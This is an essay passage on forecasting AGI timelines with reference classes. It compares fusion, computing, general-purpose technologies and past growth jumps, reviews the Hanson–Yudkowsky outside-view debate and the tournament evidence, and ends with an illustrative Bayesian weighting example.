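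Fusion researchers cannot avoid the problem by starting with a tiny plant. The National Academies' *Bringing Fusion to the U.S. Grid* (2021) explains that fusion reactions must supply most of the plasma's heat, which sets a minimum power. Most designs produce 100 to 500 megawatts of heat. But AI researchers can test their ideas on small models first. The letter in Physics Today cites electric rocket propulsion as another field that benefited from short, frequent attempts.

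*Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (Singh, Triulzi and Magee, 2020) covered a much larger sample. It sorted 97 per cent of American patents into 1,757 technologies and estimated how fast each one improves. The slowest, mechanical devices for removing hair and wrinkles, improved by 1.9 per cent a year. The fastest, software for managing networks, improved by 228.8 per cent a year, and most of the other fast-improving technologies were also software. A technology would take more than 240 years to become a hundred times better at the slowest rate and less than four years at the fastest.

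These rates are mostly indirect estimates. Researchers had measured performance over long periods for only about 30 technologies, and Singh and colleagues inferred the other rates from how central each technology's patents are in the citation network. They also argue that improvement stays roughly exponential in the long run and that apparent plateaus are temporary. But no tokamak has beaten fusion's record triple product since 1995, so such a plateau can last more than thirty years.

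### Four rival classes

If technologies are grouped by what drives them, computing is the obvious class for AGI, since AI is software that runs on chips. This class suggests fast, fairly steady improvement, with sales of each generation funding the next. But we can't derive a date for AGI from this, because nobody knows how much improvement AGI requires. AI also ran on rapidly improving chips from 1956 to 2006, yet it repeatedly missed the dates forecast for it. The case for early AGI therefore also has to rest on what changed after 2012.

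General-purpose technologies such as electricity are a reference class for AGI's consequences, and imply that these will be very large but take decades to appear. The class cannot help predict when AGI will arrive, because the delay begins once the technology works. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, uses the personal computer to estimate this delay for AI. He estimates that personal computers took about 20 years to go from being invaluable for most jobs to being used in most of them. AI companies' revenue has grown faster than computer makers' did at the same stage, so he gives an even chance that AI will take less than ten years to go from being able to do 90 per cent of knowledge-work jobs to doing half of them.

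Hanson's reference class consists of earlier jumps in growth. According to figures Yudkowsky quotes from him, animal brains doubled in size every 34 million years, the population of human hunters doubled every 230,000 years, and farming societies doubled every 860 years. The industrial economy now doubles about every 15 years. Each new mode of growth was roughly 60 to 270 times as fast as the one before. Another jump of that size would make the economy double every three weeks to three months, and Hanson's own extrapolation was one to two weeks. This class therefore implies greater consequences than the others do.

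It is vaguer about timing. In *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, Hanson (1998) thought historical trends pointed to a switch to much faster growth in about 150 years, but that date is very uncertain. The three earlier modes lasted about 16, 9 and 7 doublings, and the industrial economy has had between seven and eight since 1730. If it lasts as long as one of the earlier modes, a rough calculation puts the next jump anywhere between now and about 2150, and three past jumps are too few to narrow that range much.

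Placing AGI in the class of failed prophecies implies that its likelihood is close to zero, but a record without successes does not justify an estimate of exactly zero. By Laplace's rule, the next case has about a 1 per cent chance of success after a hundred failures and about a 0.1 per cent chance after a thousand. Most of those prophecies were religious and had no working partial version that anyone could test. AI has one, which is a good reason to leave it out of this class.

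### Hanson and Yudkowsky on the outside view

Hanson and Yudkowsky had already argued about such classes on a mailing list, in an exchange recorded in Hanson (2005), *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*. Yudkowsky said there was no outside view of when AI would arrive, because no past cases were similar enough. He took an outside view to mean asking an expert what happened the last dozen times someone tried nearly the same thing, as Kahneman did when working on a curriculum.

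Hanson still proposed a class, made up of events that somebody had predicted and described as unlike anything before. Researchers could count how many of them happened and how long they took. Yudkowsky objected that Hanson already had an idea of the answer when he chose this class, and said one might as well study predictions by people whose names end in N. Hanson replied that inside views are wrong so often that a rough comparison with past cases usually does better, and that simple linear models often beat expert intuition.

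Researchers could reduce the bias Yudkowsky complained of by fixing the rule for choosing cases before looking at any outcomes. But someone would still have to judge which rule was right, and fixing it in advance would not make the resulting class more relevant to AGI.

In 2010 Yudkowsky called answering one reference class with another "reference class tennis". To show how easy it was, he proposed a class containing self-improving AI, the origin of life and the moment when human design began to replace evolution. Judged by that class, anyone who expects things to go on much as before will look absurdly cautious. Yudkowsky did not want people to accept this argument either. He preferred to reason about causes and draw only weak, general conclusions, such as that some AI will eventually improve itself rapidly, without saying when.

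Hanson answered in the comments that he had never tried to end the discussion with one extrapolation. He saw inside and outside views as ends of a continuum, with outside views relying on surface features whose usefulness is widely known and inside views relying on deeper concepts and longer chains of inference. He asked how well past forecasts based on concepts such as "intelligence" and "self-improving" had done. Yudkowsky did not supply a track record in his reply. He suggested listing the events without labels and asking how much they imply about AI. He thought the inference from farming to self-improving AI would then look very weak.

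Yudkowsky's test for a proper outside view requires that there be many past cases and that the new case differ from them no more than they differ from one another. AGI meets the second condition when compared with moonshots, because fusion, the Human Genome Project and the Moon landing differ so much that AGI is hardly more different from them. But there are few past moonshots, and such a varied class has so wide a range of outcomes that a forecaster learns very little from placing AGI in it.

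### Where base rates have helped

The best evidence for using base rates comes from a forecasting tournament that an American intelligence research agency ran from 2011 to 2015. *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (Kokotajlo, 2019) reviews the results of the winning team, led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers. The team's volunteers answered hundreds of questions, mostly on world politics. Measured by the squared error of its probabilities, the team beat the official control group by 60 per cent in the first year and 78 per cent in the second.

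Tetlock and Mellers gave about an hour of training to randomly chosen volunteers, who then forecast more accurately than untrained volunteers in all four years. The training taught several principles, including the use of comparison classes, and the trained volunteers reported which principles they had used for a forecast. Only the use of comparison classes had a significant positive link to accuracy. The random assignment shows that the training as a whole worked, but the evidence for comparison classes is weaker because volunteers may have used them mainly on questions that had good ones.

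Tetlock ran an earlier, smaller tournament from 1987 to 2003, in which simple extrapolations of past trends beat every human expert. Like Flyvbjerg, he recommends starting with the outside view and then adjusting it.

AGI is very different from the questions in the later tournament, nearly all of which concerned events less than a year away. The organisers also chose questions for which a reasonable answer lay between 10 and 90 per cent, which largely excluded rare events. Kokotajlo notes that political events seem somewhat predictable up to two years ahead but much less so five, ten or twenty years ahead. He concluded that the results did not directly show whether reference classes work for advanced AI, but still recommended using the outside view far more than comes naturally.

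### Dropping the term, or using several classes

Two years later Kokotajlo changed his mind about the term. In *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021), he argued that people were using it for almost anything, including trend extrapolation, deference to experts, corrections for bias and the feeling that an idea sounds like science fiction. He estimated that only about 20 per cent of uses involved a reference class. He listed Cotra's model of AI timelines both among the things people call outside views and among the things they call inside views. He worried that people trusted these other methods because reference classes had done well in the tournaments. He proposed giving up both terms and naming the method instead.

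Alexander gives a 25 per cent chance that AGI will arrive after 2045, partly to allow for what he calls the outside view argument, which is that some smart people, such as the proponents of AI as a normal technology, think a long wait is possible. That allowance may be sensible, but it defers to those people's opinions and doesn't use a base rate.

A critical reviewer of Kokotajlo's post replied that people also misuse words such as "truth" and "capitalism", but nobody gives those up. Another reader still found it useful to distinguish reasoning based on patterns, roughly the outside view, from reasoning about mechanisms. Kokotajlo accepted that a milder version of his advice would be sensible, but stood by the original. His advice to avoid the term "outside view" is helpful in the dispute over AGI, because people apply that term both to extending the trend in AI's abilities and to citing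 fusion's delays, and these two methods lead to opposite conclusions.

In *Multitudinous outside views*, the superforecaster David Manheim argues for keeping the outside view but using several of them. In March 2020, for example, the obvious reference class for Covid-19 was new infectious diseases of the previous decade, and it was badly wrong.

A reader offered $100 to anyone who could work out how to choose among outside views. Manheim argued that averaging several models usually beats relying on one, but that working out what each model can and cannot explain is better still. He did not think better weights were the answer. He also warned that a more complicated model can make a forecaster overconfident. Some Covid forecasters replaced a simple trend with an epidemic model and got a much narrower range of outcomes, which proved wrong when schools reopened or people changed their behaviour.

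### An illustrative update

Weights can at least show what a disagreement depends on. Suppose a forecaster considers only two possibilities, that AI behaves like fusion and that it behaves like computing, and starts with a weight of 50 per cent on each. AI then progresses faster than most people had forecast. Suppose this had a 10 per cent chance of happening if AI behaves like fusion and a 50 per cent chance if it behaves like computing. All these numbers are invented for the example. By Bayes' rule,

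new weight on fusion = (0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.17

The weight on computing rises to 83 per cent. The table shows how the result changes with other assumptions.

| Starting weight on fusion | Chance of fast progress if AI is like fusion | Chance if AI is like computing | New weight on fusion | New weight on computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 50% | 17% | 83% |
| 50% | 1% | 50% | 2% | 98% |
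| 50% | 25% | 50% | 33% | 67% |
| 50% | 40% | 50% | 44% | 56% |
| 90% | 10% | 50% | 64% | 36% |

Only the ratio of the two chances matters, and people disagree about it. In the comments on *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling*, its author told a critic that AI's progress since 2018 was no reason to raise the probability of a rapid advance by 2030, and that the passing of time should if anything have lowered it. In the example, this means treating the progress as equally likely under both possibilities, so the weights stay at 50 per cent.

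The history of fusion gives a better reason to doubt the 10 per cent. By 1980 tokamaks had improved faster than computer chips for a decade, and an observer might have made the same calculation and become fairly sure that fusion behaved like computing. Rapid early progress is therefore not so unlikely in a technology that later stalls, and 25 or 40 per cent may be more reasonable.

Counting the same evidence more than once causes an error in the other direction. The 2022 tournament produced four surprising results about AI. If each favoured computing over fusion by five to one and a forecaster treated them as independent, the combined ratio would be 625 to one, and the weight on fusion would fall to 0.2 per cent. But the four results had a common cause, so the true ratio is much closer to five to one.

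The example also leaves out other possibilities, such as that AI might behave like self-driving cars, with impressive early progress and then a long delay before anyone can rely on it unsupervised. Suppose the forecaster starts with equal weight on fusion, computing and self-driving cars, and fast progress is as likely with the cars as with computing. After seeing fast progress, the forecaster gives fusion 9 per cent of the weight, and computing and the cars 45 per cent each.

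Suppose the chance of AGI by 2040 is 5 per cent if AGI develops like fusion, 60 per cent if it develops like computing and 20 per cent if it develops like the cars. Fast progress on tests would then raise the overall chance from 28 to 37 per cent. With only fusion and computing in the example, the same evidence would raise it from 33 to 51 per cent. Evidence about reliability, such as how often AI correctly finishes a long piece of work without supervision, would help show whether AGI is more like computing or the cars, but more fast progress on tests would not.
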